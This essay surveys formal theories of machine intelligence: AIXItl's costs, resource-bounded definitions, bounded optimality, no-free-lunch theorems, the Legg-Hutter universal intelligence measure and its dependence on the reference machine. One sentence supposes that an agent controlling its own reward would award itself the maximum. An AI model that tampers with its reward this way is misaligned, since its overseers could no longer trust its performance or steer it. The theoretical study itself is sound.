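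### AIXItl and the cost of trying every program

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program can always settle on AIXI's next action, even if it can keep revising its guess, partly because two actions may be equally good. A program can eventually settle on the next action of an agent whose expected reward is within a chosen margin of the best, but nobody can tell from its guesses when it has settled.

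Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a version that does finish each computation. This agent, AIXItl, chooses among programs that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps per action. Each program outputs an action together with an estimate of the reward to come. If AIXItl simply followed the highest estimate, it would favour programs that exaggerate. It therefore uses only programs with a proof that they never overestimate, judged by the expected reward under AIXI's weighting. It works as follows:

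1. Before the first action, it checks every string of *m* bits and keeps those that prove this property of some program.
2. It discards any program longer than *l* bits.
3. At each step, it runs all the remaining programs, and gives an estimate of 0 to any that has not answered after *t* steps.
4. It takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.

The preparation takes on the order of *m*² · 2ᵐ steps, and each action takes on the order of 2ˡ · *t* steps. If *l* is 100 bits and *t* is a million, each action takes about 10³⁶ steps, which would take a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second about 40 billion years. 100 bits is only about twelve characters of text, and every further bit doubles the time.

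AIXItl's own program is very short because it contains only fixed instructions and the three limits. This is compatible with Legg's size bound because a time limit excludes the very slow computations that make a long program necessary. AIXItl needs a long running time instead of a long program. Hutter's example of a short but slow computation is breaking RSA encryption. The rule for recovering a message from the public key is short, since it only has to find two prime factors and apply a simple formula, but finding the factors takes far too long.

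AIXItl's estimate is guaranteed to be always at least as high as that of any program that meets the conditions. Hutter acknowledges several gaps in this guarantee. A good program may have no short proof that its estimates are sound, or no proof at all. It may also choose good actions without being able to justify a high estimate in time. And since AIXItl can switch programs at any step, each program may have to continue a plan that another began. AIXItl also needs about 2ˡ times as long as the programs it chooses among. Hutter would have preferred an agent that is at least as good as every program with time limit *t* and keeps to that limit itself, but he thinks none may exist.

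*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) removes AIXItl's limit on program length and replaces its time limit with programming languages in which every program finishes. This widens the class of environments, but no such language covers all computable environments, by another diagonal argument.

### Definitions that start from limited resources

Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. These are insufficient for a problem when the system does not know a perfect procedure for solving it or has no time to carry one out. Wang requires the system to be finite, with roughly constant speed and memory. It must also work in real time, where new tasks can arrive at any moment and answers lose value with delay. Finally, it must be open to tasks with any content, provided they come in a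 form it can take in.

Under these conditions, no answer is certain to be the best, because the future may differ from the past and the system has to leave some relevant possibilities unexamined. Wang uses "adaptation" to mean adjusting to past experience, whether or not the adjustment turns out well. A program that played perfect chess by following every line to the end would not count as intelligent for doing so, because it would have all the knowledge and resources the task requires.

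Legg and Hutter considered resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong", as Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* quotes them. They thought it would be odd to call a machine unintelligent because a new kind of computer had made it very powerful, and that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. Wang replies that limited and unlimited systems have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system does not necessarily become like an unlimited one as its resources grow. AIXItl provides some support for both views, since Hutter expects its behaviour to approach AIXI's as its limits rise, but at any practical setting it can search only trivially short programs.

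Wang's definition is harder to use for comparing agents, because two systems may make equally good use of their experience and still succeed in very different numbers of contexts. Crosby and Shevlin, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), suggest giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would be closer to how people describe animals and human experts. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) combines the two ideas by defining intelligence under finite energy, time and memory, but counting a system's internal structure only if it improves prediction, control and robustness across a range of environments.

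### The best program for a given machine

In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, kept success as the standard but changed what the agent has to optimise. A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every moment. Working out that action takes time, however, and the environment does not wait. A chess program that searches every line to the end may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Russell and Subramanian therefore look for the best program for a particular machine, *M*:

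*l*ₒₚₜ = the program *l*, among those that *M* can run, with the highest *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**)

*V* is the average utility that a program achieves on the machine *M* over a set of environments **E**, weighted by the probability of each. An agent is bounded optimal if it runs a program with the highest *V* possible on *M*. Such a program always exists, because *M* can hold only finitely many programs. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold any one of 2 to the power 2²⁶ programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected results at tournament chess against a given group of grandmasters. The computer running it is bounded optimal even if a larger computer would beat it. A finite agent can therefore be optimal for its hardware without being maximally general.

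Russell and Subramanian give an example with three rules for choosing an action, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The best program uses the 2-second rule if the agent has 4 seconds and the 7-second rule if it has 8. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time within 10 seconds, the 7-second rule alone averages only 0.21, because it usually finishes too late. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule averages 0.25, and no combination of the three does better.

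They also simulated a mail-sorting machine that has to send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of rules did about 7% better than the best single rule on the same hardware.

Some generality takes little extra computing power on this approach. For a given task, a program can run the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best ones for 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, until the actual deadline arrives. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as a program designed for that deadline. One factor of two makes up for the time spent on the shorter runs, and the other for deadlines that fall between two doublings. This takes far less computation than AIXItl because only the deadline varies, while the task stays the same.

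A larger memory does not always lead to a better result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. If they play a fixed number of rounds and have unlimited resources, the only equilibrium is for both to betray every time. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem of Neyman's that if the players' number of memory states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

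Bounded optimality ranks programs for one machine and one weighting of environments, so it cannot by itself compare a bounded-optimal pocket calculator with a poorly programmed supercomputer.

### Notebooks, libraries and more computers

A machine with 1,000 states can recall 10 bits if it has a sheet of paper, because it can write them down one at a time and read them back. The counting argument still applies to the machine and the paper together, which need at least 1,024 joint states. But the machine's range is wider wherever it can use paper, and that range can keep growing as long as someone supplies more paper. Recall with paper is a different context from recall without it, so a fair comparison must give paper to both agents or to neither.

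Stored knowledge can also make the agent's own program shorter. Most of the predictor's length in Lemma 4.2 comes from *h*. A short program that read *h* from a file would succeed on the same class of sequences, although the program and file together would still total about *n* bits. Observation cannot replace the file, because Legg's theorem holds even with unlimited observation of the sequence. Hutter has a related result for AIXI. If AIXI starts with useful knowledge, the bound on its errors depends roughly on the complexity that remains given that knowledge.

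Extra computing power helps much less when an agent relies on blind search. A million computers would let AIXItl search programs only about 20 bits longer in the same time, which is less than three characters of text. Hutter accepts that, in practice, designers should build in special-purpose methods from the start to reduce the computation. These methods can save enormous amounts of time, but only on the problems they fit.

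## No-free-lunch theorems and what they assume

The no-free-lunch theorems show that every method of learning or searching has the same average success over all possible problems of a certain kind. David Wolpert proved such theorems for learning from examples in the 1990s. In 1997 he and William Macready proved one for optimisation, the search for the best of many options. The proofs are sound, but they give every possible problem the same weight, and almost all possible problems have no pattern to learn. This weakens the common argument that the theorems rule out general-purpose methods or general agents.

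### Eight ways to label three objects

Three objects each have a label, 0 or 1, so there are eight possible labellings. A learner sees the labels of the first two objects and guesses the label of the third. One learner, the copier, guesses the label that the first two objects share, or 0 if their labels differ. Another, the contrarian, always guesses the opposite of the copier.

| Labelling | Labels seen | Copier | Contrarian |
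|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 001 | 0, 0 | wrong | right |
| 010 | 0, 1 | right | wrong |
| 011 | 0, 1 | wrong | right |
| 100 | 1, 0 | right | wrong |
| 101 | 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 110 | 1, 1 | wrong | right |
| 111 | 1, 1 | right | wrong |

Both learners are right in four cases out of eight, and so is any other learner. The eight labellings form four pairs that differ only in the third label, such as 010 and 011. A learner sees the same two labels in both members of a pair, so it makes the same guess, which is right in one and wrong in the other. Random guessing also averages 50%, since a learner that guesses 1 with probability 0.7 is right 70% of the time in one member of the pair and 30% in the other.

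In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give a similar example, in which someone predicts each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 prediction rules. Every rule is right on all three days in one history, on two days in three histories, on one day in three histories, and on no days in one history. The rules have the same spread of scores as well as the same average, so a measure of evenness can't distinguish them either. Rules that give probabilities can differ in their spread. A rule that always gives a probability of 50% scores one half in every history, but its average is still one half.

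### The theorem for learning from examples

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, state a simple version of Wolpert's theorem. There is a finite set of inputs and a finite set *Y* of labels, and a problem is any function that gives each input a label. The learner sees the correct labels of some inputs and guesses the rest. Its loss is the share of these unseen inputs that it gets wrong. If every function is equally likely, then for any learner and any choice of training inputs:

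expected loss = (|*Y*| − 1) / |*Y*|

Here |*Y*| is the number of labels. The expected loss is 1/2 with two labels and 9/10 with ten, the same as for blind guessing. The proof generalises the pairing argument by showing that every label remains equally likely for each unseen input, whatever labels the learner has seen. Wolpert's version also covers partly random labels.

The theorem counts only unseen inputs because memory would otherwise give some learners an advantage. In the three-object case, a learner that repeats the two labels it saw and guesses the third averages 5/6 accuracy over all three objects, while one that forgets both labels and guesses all three averages 1/2. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that most of learning theory also counts inputs the learner has seen.

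The theorem also assumes that each guess is scored as either right or wrong. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert points out that algorithms can have different average scores under other rules, such as squared error. For example, suppose the correct answer is always 0 or 1, but a learner may guess any number between them. A guess of 0.5 always has a squared error of 0.25, while a guess of 0 or 1 has a squared error of 0.5 on average. A learner that always guesses 0.5 therefore does better, even though it has learned nothing from the examples.

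Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, applies the result to cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning methods. It tests each method on examples held back from training and picks the one with the fewest errors. "Anti-cross-validation" picks the one with the most errors. When predictions are scored only as right or wrong, anti-cross-validation does better than cross-validation on as many problems as it does worse.

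### The theorem for search

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) consider functions that assign each point in a finite set one of finitely many values. An algorithm visits one point at a time and learns its value. It can use everything it has seen to choose the next point, but it never revisits a point. They prove (Theorem 1) that every deterministic algorithm finds any given sequence of values on the same number of functions. Any measure of success that depends only on the values found therefore has the same average over all these functions for every algorithm. They extend the result to algorithms that make random choices.

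Three boxes each hold a prize or nothing, and a searcher may open two. One searcher always opens boxes 1 and 2. Another opens box 1, then box 2 if box 1 held a prize and box 3 if it did not. Each finds at least one prize in six of the eight possible arrangements. By the same reasoning, someone looking for the highest point of an unknown landscape does no better on average by climbing than by descending.

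The ban on returning to old points matters because a searcher who forgets and opens box 1 twice finds a prize in only four arrangements. Wolpert and Macready acknowledge that many practical algorithms revisit points, and they count only the different points visited when comparing them. Their theorem doesn't cover running time.

Two algorithms with the same average score can still differ when compared problem by problem. Suppose one scores 0.3, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 on four problems, and the other scores 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on the same four. Both average 0.15, but the second wins three times by 0.1 and loses once by 0.3. Wolpert and Macready show that such asymmetries are compatible with their theorem.

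### Hibbard's theorem for agents

Neither theorem covers agents in general, because an agent's action can affect everything that happens afterwards, whereas a guess about a label does not change the label. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) proves a similar result for agents. The journal version, *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, appeared in an issue dated December 2009.

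Hibbard starts from Legg and Hutter's measure, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. He replaces these environments with finite-state machines. Each machine has a fixed number of states, and each action in each state leads to a fixed next state, observation and reward. He includes all machines whose number of states lies within some range. He gives each number of states a weight and divides that weight equally among the machines with that many states.

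Hibbard then adds the condition that a machine never repeats a state before the agent's time is up. Under this condition, every agent has the same measured intelligence, the plain average of the possible rewards (Proposition 2). If the possible rewards are 0, 0.2 and 1, every agent scores 0.4.

To prove this, Hibbard takes any state and action and matches each machine with others that differ only in the reward for taking that action in that state. The agent behaves the same way in all of them until it receives that reward, so it is equally likely to reach the state and take the action in each. Each possible reward is therefore equally common at every step, whatever the agent has learned.

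Without the condition, agents' averages can differ even when all environments have equal weight. In a small example, each environment has only one state, and the agent can go left or right. Each action always gives 0 or always gives 1, so there are four environments. One agent starts by going left, then keeps going left if it gets 1 and switches permanently to right if it gets 0. Over 100 steps, it gets a total of 100 in each of the two environments where left gives 1, 99 where only right does, and 0 where neither does. It averages about 0.75 per step, while an agent that always goes left averages 0.5. The first agent does better because what it learns at the first step still holds at later steps.

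Hibbard thinks the real universe meets his condition, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from repeating a state exactly. But he adds that people make predictions by recognising situations similar to earlier ones. If all environments have equal weight, a similar situation is no more likely to have a similar outcome than any other situation. He concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. He suggests using environments written as programs in an ordinary programming language, with upper and lower limits on their length and with numbers for actions and observations. Small changes in what an agent does will then often have small effects.

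### From equal averages to "no agent is general"

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes general intelligence as "essentially futile" if the no-free-lunch theorems are right to ignore structure in the world, and rejects that conclusion as contrary to experience. Others use the theorems against particular definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) do in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* and Majumdar (2026) does in *The Relativity of AGI*. Spelled out, the argument that no agent is general has three premises:

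1. If every possible problem has equal weight, all agents have the same average score.
2. This average measures how general an agent is.
3. An agent is general only if it is more general than one that acts at random.

The conclusion follows, since an agent that acts at random has the same average as any other. The theorems establish premise 1 for the classes of problems they cover, and premise 3 is hard to deny, so the argument depends on premise 2.

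Giving every context equal weight doesn't by itself make agents' averages equal. With equal weights on the four contexts in the earlier table, the generalist averages 0.4, the lopsided agent 0.275, the specialist 0.25 and the weak all-rounder 0.1. The averages must be equal when the class contains every possible function, because for each problem where a guess is right there is then another, with the same evidence, where it is wrong. Wolpert and Macready's theorem also holds for some smaller classes with a similar symmetry, such as the class of all rearrangements of one fixed list of function values.

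Almost all possible functions are patternless. With 1,000 objects and two labels, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings, and fewer than one in 10³⁰ has a description more than 100 bits shorter than a full list of the labels. If all labellings are equally likely, a learner could see 999 labels, all of them 1, and the last could still be 0 or 1 with equal probability. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, giving equal weight to all possible sequences of sky colours would make a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues, who call this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". All learners therefore do equally well there.

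Wolpert and Macready accept that the problems people actually face do not have equal weights, and Wolpert never claimed that all algorithms do equally well in practice. They argue that structure in the world justifies choosing an algorithm only if someone knows the structure and builds it into the algorithm. They also show that the algorithms' averages are equal again when taken over all possible weightings instead of over problems, so they regard equal weights as typical of weightings in general.

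Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this leaves the same problem, because an average over weightings also needs a weighting, and nobody has justified making that one uniform. They also doubt that the idea of an objective probability distribution from which the universe's learning problems are drawn makes sense. They think Wolpert's critics were wrong to accept that they had to defend some other distribution, because Wolpert needed to defend his.

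Wolpert had made a weaker claim in 1992, that no one can rule out a patternless universe by reasoning alone. This claim is much harder to dispute. It means that without assumptions about the world, no one can prove that one learner will do better than another. But the lack of such a proof doesn't show that the learners are equally good, so the weaker claim can't support premise 2.

### Giving simple problems more weight

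In the three-object case, a small change in the weights gives the learners different chances of being right. If 000 and 111 each have a weight of 0.2 and the other six labellings each have 0.1, the copier is right with probability 0.6 and the contrarian with probability 0.4.

Lattimore and Hutter do something similar for much larger problems. They use Solomonoff's weighting, which bases a function's weight on the programs that produce it, with short programs counting most. This formalizes Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more trust. They prove that when there are two labels and only a fixed number of inputs remain unseen, some learner has an expected loss below 1/2 if the set of inputs is large enough (Proposition 1).

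The proof uses a crude learner. If every training label is 1, it guesses 1 for the rest. Otherwise it follows a fixed rule that does at least as well as chance on average. As the number of inputs grows, the weight of the function that labels everything 1 never falls below a fixed minimum, while the total weight of the functions that match it on all the training inputs but differ later shrinks to zero. If that minimum were 0.01, the proof would guarantee a loss of about 0.495 instead of 0.5. Lattimore and Hutter call the proposition "extremely weak".

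They obtain a much stronger result for a learner that chooses the simplest function consistent with the labels it has seen (Theorem 14). If a small random sample of the inputs serves as training data, its loss is at most roughly:

2 × (complexity of the true function in bits) / (number of training inputs)

With a million inputs, 100,000 training labels and a function that takes 500 bits to describe, the bound is about 1%. Constants that Lattimore and Hutter estimate at 100 to 500 bits each could add up to about one percentage point. The bound holds for each function separately, so it does not depend on how likely simple functions are. The same learner does well on every problem that is simple compared with the number of examples.

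The learner still needs a good sample. For example, if each of the sixteen four-bit strings is labeled with its first bit and the learner sees only the eight that begin with 0, the simplest function that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. A random sample would very likely reveal the rule. Lattimore and Hutter believe that without good training data even the best learner is unlikely to do well under Solomonoff's weighting. Their own learner is also not computable, because it has to find the simplest function. They suggest approximating it with standard compression programs.

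Simplicity helps less with search. If one box in a million holds a prize, the arrangement has a short description, since naming the box takes about 20 bits. But if every box is equally likely to hold the prize, a searcher has to open about 500,000 boxes on average. Opening an empty box rules out only that box, whereas a single label can rule out many simple functions. Lattimore and Hutter prove nothing about optimisation, and remark only that it is more complex because the algorithm's actions affect what it observes later.

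### Is simplicity an assumption about the world?

The copier's advantage came from the choice of weights. If 001 and 110 have the larger weights instead of 000 and 111, the contrarian is right with probability 0.6 and the copier with probability 0.4. Anyone who prefers the copier is assuming that the world contains more problems like 000 than like 001.

Lattimore and Hutter concede that favouring simplicity is a bias towards certain problems, but they defend it as a universal bias because it does not favour one kind of structured problem over another. It is less specific than assuming that labels depend on colour, or that a function's values vary smoothly from one point to the next. But it would be the wrong assumption in a patternless world, and no proof rules out our world becoming patternless. The past success of simple theories is evidence only for someone who already expects past patterns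 to continue, a difficulty David Hume raised about all inductive reasoning.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this objection sets too strict a requirement for an algorithm. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses that the user considers worth trying. The model contains the assumptions about the world, and the user has to justify it for each application. The algorithm only needs to do well relative to whichever model it gets. By this standard, there are good reasons to prefer cross-validation to anti-cross-validation.

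This defence of algorithms is harder to apply to whole agents. An agent, as defined at the start, is a complete rule from histories to actions, so if it chooses its own models, its method of choosing them is part of the rule. The agent then has assumptions of its own, and it will do badly where they are false. The rejoinder therefore shows that no agent is general without some favourable assumption about its environment. It doesn't show that all agents are equally general, because that also requires the assumption that every possible problem should count equally.

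### Equal averages and certain failure

The forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* says no-free-lunch theorems show that no computable intelligence can perform well in all environments. That is closer to the diagonal argument, which proves that each computable agent fails in at least one computable environment. Unlike Wolpert's theorem, the diagonal argument needs no weighting, and one agent may still have a far higher average than another. But Wolpert's theorem also covers learners that no program can implement.

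The two results also concern different sequences. A fair coin that decides every bit gives equal weight to all sequences of the same length. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's observation that the resulting infinite sequence is incomputable with probability 1. The computable sequences, including every sequence that the diagonal argument constructs, therefore have a total weight of zero. An agent's failure on its own diagonal sequence does not affect its average under this weighting.

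Even without the uniform average, for every learner there is a problem on which it does no better than chance, although another learner does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard this more modest result as the sound part of the no-free-lunch theorems. They mention a textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David that measures error on seen inputs as well as unseen ones. If a learner sees at most half the inputs, there is a problem on which its expected error is above 1/4, while some other learner makes no errors.

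This weaker statement allows some learners to be better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that the philosopher Gordon Belot proved results of this kind in 2021 for computable rules that predict infinite sequences. Under several standards of success, every such rule has a rival that succeeds on all the same sequences and more. So no rule is best, but we can rank the rival above the original rule without weighting the sequences. Belot also proved that every rule has an "evil twin", a rule that succeeds only on sequences where the first one fails. Ranking these two requires a judgement about which sequences matter more.

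## An average over all computable environments, and its dependence on the reference machine

A rule and its evil twin succeed on different sequences, so comparing them requires a weighting. Legg and Hutter's formula supplies one for agents. It weights each computable environment by its simplicity and adds up the rewards that the agent can expect in all of them:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. The sum runs over all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. Legg and Hutter call Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, the agent's universal intelligence. It puts all agents on one scale, but their order can change with the reference machine used to define *K*.

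### What the formula adds up

The limit on total reward replaces discounting. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan much more than 20 steps ahead, and for any fixed factor, some task requires planning further ahead. Looking five steps ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter did not want an adjustable setting in their definition, so they let each environment determine the timing of its rewards. A game meets the limit if it pays 1/2 for the first correct answer, 1/4 for the second and 1/8 for the third, but not if it pays 0.1 at every step forever.

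The real world has no such limit. Legg and Hutter reply that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world and strictly belongs to a separate goal system. They put it in the environment for convenience. They would not give the agent control of it, because a perfect agent would then award itself the maximum reward.

The formula has no separate term for the goal because the goal is part of the environment. A complicated goal takes more bits to describe, so it lowers the environment's weight. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces rewards with a utility function that scores the whole history. An optimal policy still exists if this function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future can change the score only slightly.

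An environment whose shortest program has 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. No program that the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of all the weights at or below 1. Υ therefore lies between 0 and 1. As Leike and Hutter note, no agent reaches either end, because one computable environment gives every agent the maximum reward and another gives every agent none.

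### Why simple environments count for more

Infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight if the weights must add up to 1. At 0.001 each, a thousand environments would use up the whole total, and any smaller positive weight would still leave room for only finitely many. If each had a weight of zero, every agent would score zero.

This already forces a weak preference for simplicity. At most a thousand environments can have a weight of 0.001 or more, so every environment beyond some level of complexity must have a smaller weight, and the same is true for any other threshold. But the weighting could still favour complicated environments among the first trillion, and the argument gives no reason to halve the weight for each extra bit of complexity.

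Legg and Hutter base their choice on Occam's razor. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but someone who answered 58 would be marked wrong. They conclude that a measure of intelligence should, on average, reward agents for preferring simple explanations.

They add "on average" because Occam's razor sometimes fails. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying yes wins the note and saying no loses it. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player has learned to say yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that note. A player who had not noticed the pattern might say no and survive. The version without the shooting has a shorter program, so it gets more weight. If the exception takes ten bits to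 describe, the deadly version has about a thousandth of the weight of the harmless one, and the sensible player has the higher average over the two.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One can reject that appeal and still keep the weighted average by choosing other weights.

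### From the random agent to AIXI

Legg and Hutter test the formula on a series of agents whose order seems obvious. A random agent ranks lowest, since it does well only in environments where almost any action works. An agent that tried to fail would score still lower, but Leike and Hutter point out that the lowest possible score is as hard to achieve as the highest. An agent that always minimises its reward needs to know as much about its environment as one that maximises it.

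Deep Blue also scores very low. It does nothing useful in environments other than chess, and if the shortest program for chess had 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most about 10⁻³⁰¹ to its score. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. This learner takes the action with the best record with 90% probability and otherwise acts at random.

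The simple learner misses some easy patterns. One environment rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one, so the best policy is to alternate between up and down. The learner cannot learn to alternate because its table records the current observation but not the last action. A second learner, whose table covers the last two steps, can learn this policy.

Both learners are also shortsighted. In another environment, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down at the next step. Climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice, but an agent that looks only at the next reward will rest. A third learner adds up its estimates of the next two rewards, so it climbs.

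These comparisons are informal. Legg and Hutter argue that the simple learner beats the random agent in almost all environments, but there are exceptions with short descriptions. An environment with two actions could copy the learner's table and reward only the action with the worse record. The learner would choose that action 5% of the time, compared with 50% for the random agent. The ranking holds only if such environments have less total weight than those where past rewards are a good guide.

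Legg and Hutter concede that more complex agents are usually hard to rank, and they don't know where a human would rank. A person should master extremely simple environments, but much of the brain specialises in information from human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might score almost as well.

### How AIXI chooses, and why it comes first

AIXI is the agent π that maximizes Υ(π). It starts by giving each environment μ the weight 2^(−*K*(μ)). After each step, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability of what just happened under that environment. It then considers all possible futures under the new weights and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

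Suppose the shortest programs for two environments are 10 and 13 bits long. The first environment starts with eight times the weight of the second. If each observation is twice as likely in the second environment, it offsets one bit of complexity, so the weights are equal after three observations. After ten, the second environment has 128 times the weight of the first.

AIXI has the top score by construction, because it is the best policy for an environment drawn at random with these weights. Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI. The top score is therefore not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent or, if we already accept that it is, that Υ measures intelligence.

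No program can compute AIXI's weights, because no program can compute *K*. Legg and Hutter say that even if *K* were supplied, computing the expected rewards accurately would be infeasible in practice. Υ is also uncomputable, so they offer it as a definition rather than a test. They compare it to defining a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, which nobody can fully check either. If people defined randomness by a fixed list of checks, someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all.

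The definition also leaves out the computing resources the agent uses to choose its actions. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes this difference from its own measure, which counts the computing work needed to reach a goal. A huge table of precomputed answers gets the same Υ as an efficient program with the same behaviour. Legg and Hutter accept this because they want to measure how well the agent does.

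Υ is still used as a theoretical measure. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it as background for describing levels of machine intelligence on a continuum, with AIXI at the far end. The paper doesn't need exact scores for this, since it uses the continuum partly to justify not drawing sharp boundaries. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six kinds of definition, including those based on reward, and prefers one based on predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions. He considers predictive ability easier to test in both people and machines.

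### When a specialist comes first

The weights in the table of four contexts follow the same pattern as those in Υ. Suppose the reference machine encodes context A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. The code lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, so the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Another machine could encode D as 0, C as 10, A as 110 and B as 111.

| Agent | Average with the first codes | Average with the second codes |
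|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lopsided agent | 0.2 | 0.3375 |
| Weak all-rounder | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the first codes, the specialist wins even though it fails completely in three of the four contexts. A weighted average measures an agent's overall level of performance, so a high enough score in one heavily weighted context makes up for any number of failures elsewhere. Here the specialist beats the generalist whenever A has a weight above 0.4. Deep Blue does badly on Υ because chess takes many bits to describe and therefore has little weight. Υ does not penalize specialization itself, and a specialist that was perfect in a very simple environment could score much higher.

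With the second codes, the specialist drops to third place, even though its behaviour and the contexts are the same. Only the lengths of the contexts' descriptions have changed, none by more than two bits.

### Why "up to a constant" does not protect a ranking

The usual reason not to worry about the choice of machine is the invariance theorem, by which changing the machine changes *K* by at most a constant. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists prove only theorems that hold for every machine and treat the choice between machines as largely insignificant, because the probabilities that two universal machines assign to a string differ by at most a constant factor.

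The choice of reference machine matters little when predicting a long sequence. Leike and Hutter explain that a different machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. A predictor that makes 100 extra mistakes in its first million guesses is still right almost all the time, and those mistakes matter less as the sequence continues.

The ranking of agents has no such protection. If complexities change by at most *c* bits, each weight, and therefore each agent's score, can grow or shrink by a factor of up to 2ᶜ. This guarantees that one agent stays ahead of another only if its score was more than 2²ᶜ times as high, which for ten bits is a factor of about a million. All scores lie below 1, and Leike and Hutter mention that a symmetric weighting gives the random agent a score of 1/2. Under such a weighting, no agent can score more than twice as much as the random agent, while a change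 of even one bit requires a factor of four to guarantee that an agent stays ahead of it.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds the same exponential growth in guarantees for trained predictors. Changing the reference machine and rescaling the weights to add up to 1 can increase a weight by a factor of up to 4ᶜ, where c is the interpreter's length in bits. The guarantee keeps its form, but with a 100-bit interpreter the factor could be about 10⁶⁰.

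Υ fixes the weights of the environments before any agent acts, and no data revise them. The common reply that data eventually outweigh the initial choice of machine therefore does not apply to Υ, although Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, reports that the weightings from different machines converge as more data come in. An agent such as AIXI revises its own weights, but it also chooses what to observe, and it may never make the observation that would correct a bad start.

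Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the order of agents can change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. They also found that the order of their own example agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine, but they did not prove either claim.

### Priors that make AIXI behave badly

In 2015, Leike and Hutter showed that when nothing restricts the reference machine, a designer can give almost all the weight to one chosen environment. They call an initial weighting a universal prior if it gives every computable environment some weight. Mixing any computable environment into a universal prior, in any proportion short of the whole, produces another universal prior, so even a weighting this lopsided meets the definition.

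Leike and Hutter's "indifference prior" makes all actions equally good for an agent with a fixed lifetime of *m* steps. Every program on the new reference machine starts with a key of *m* bits, one for each step. Where the bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's two available actions at that step. With a lifetime of two steps, there are four keys: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Whichever two actions the agent takes, the four keys turn them into each of the four possible sequences exactly once. Every plan therefore leads to the same mixture of outcomes, so AIXI has no reason to prefer one over another. Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural, since even its shortest program has more than *m* bits, and the method fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

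The "dogmatic prior" is more troubling because it can make AIXI follow any chosen computable policy, such as always going left. The designer adds an environment that behaves normally while the agent goes left, but gives it zero reward forever once it goes right. Suppose this environment has 100 times the weight of all the others together. The agent then expects at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, per step from going right. If going left earns 0.1 per step, the agent will go left forever, even if going right would actually earn 1 per step.

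Experience does not correct the mistake. As long as the agent goes left, the hellish environment and the normal mixture give the same observations, so their relative weights never change. The agent will test the threat only if it expects less than about 0.01 from going left.

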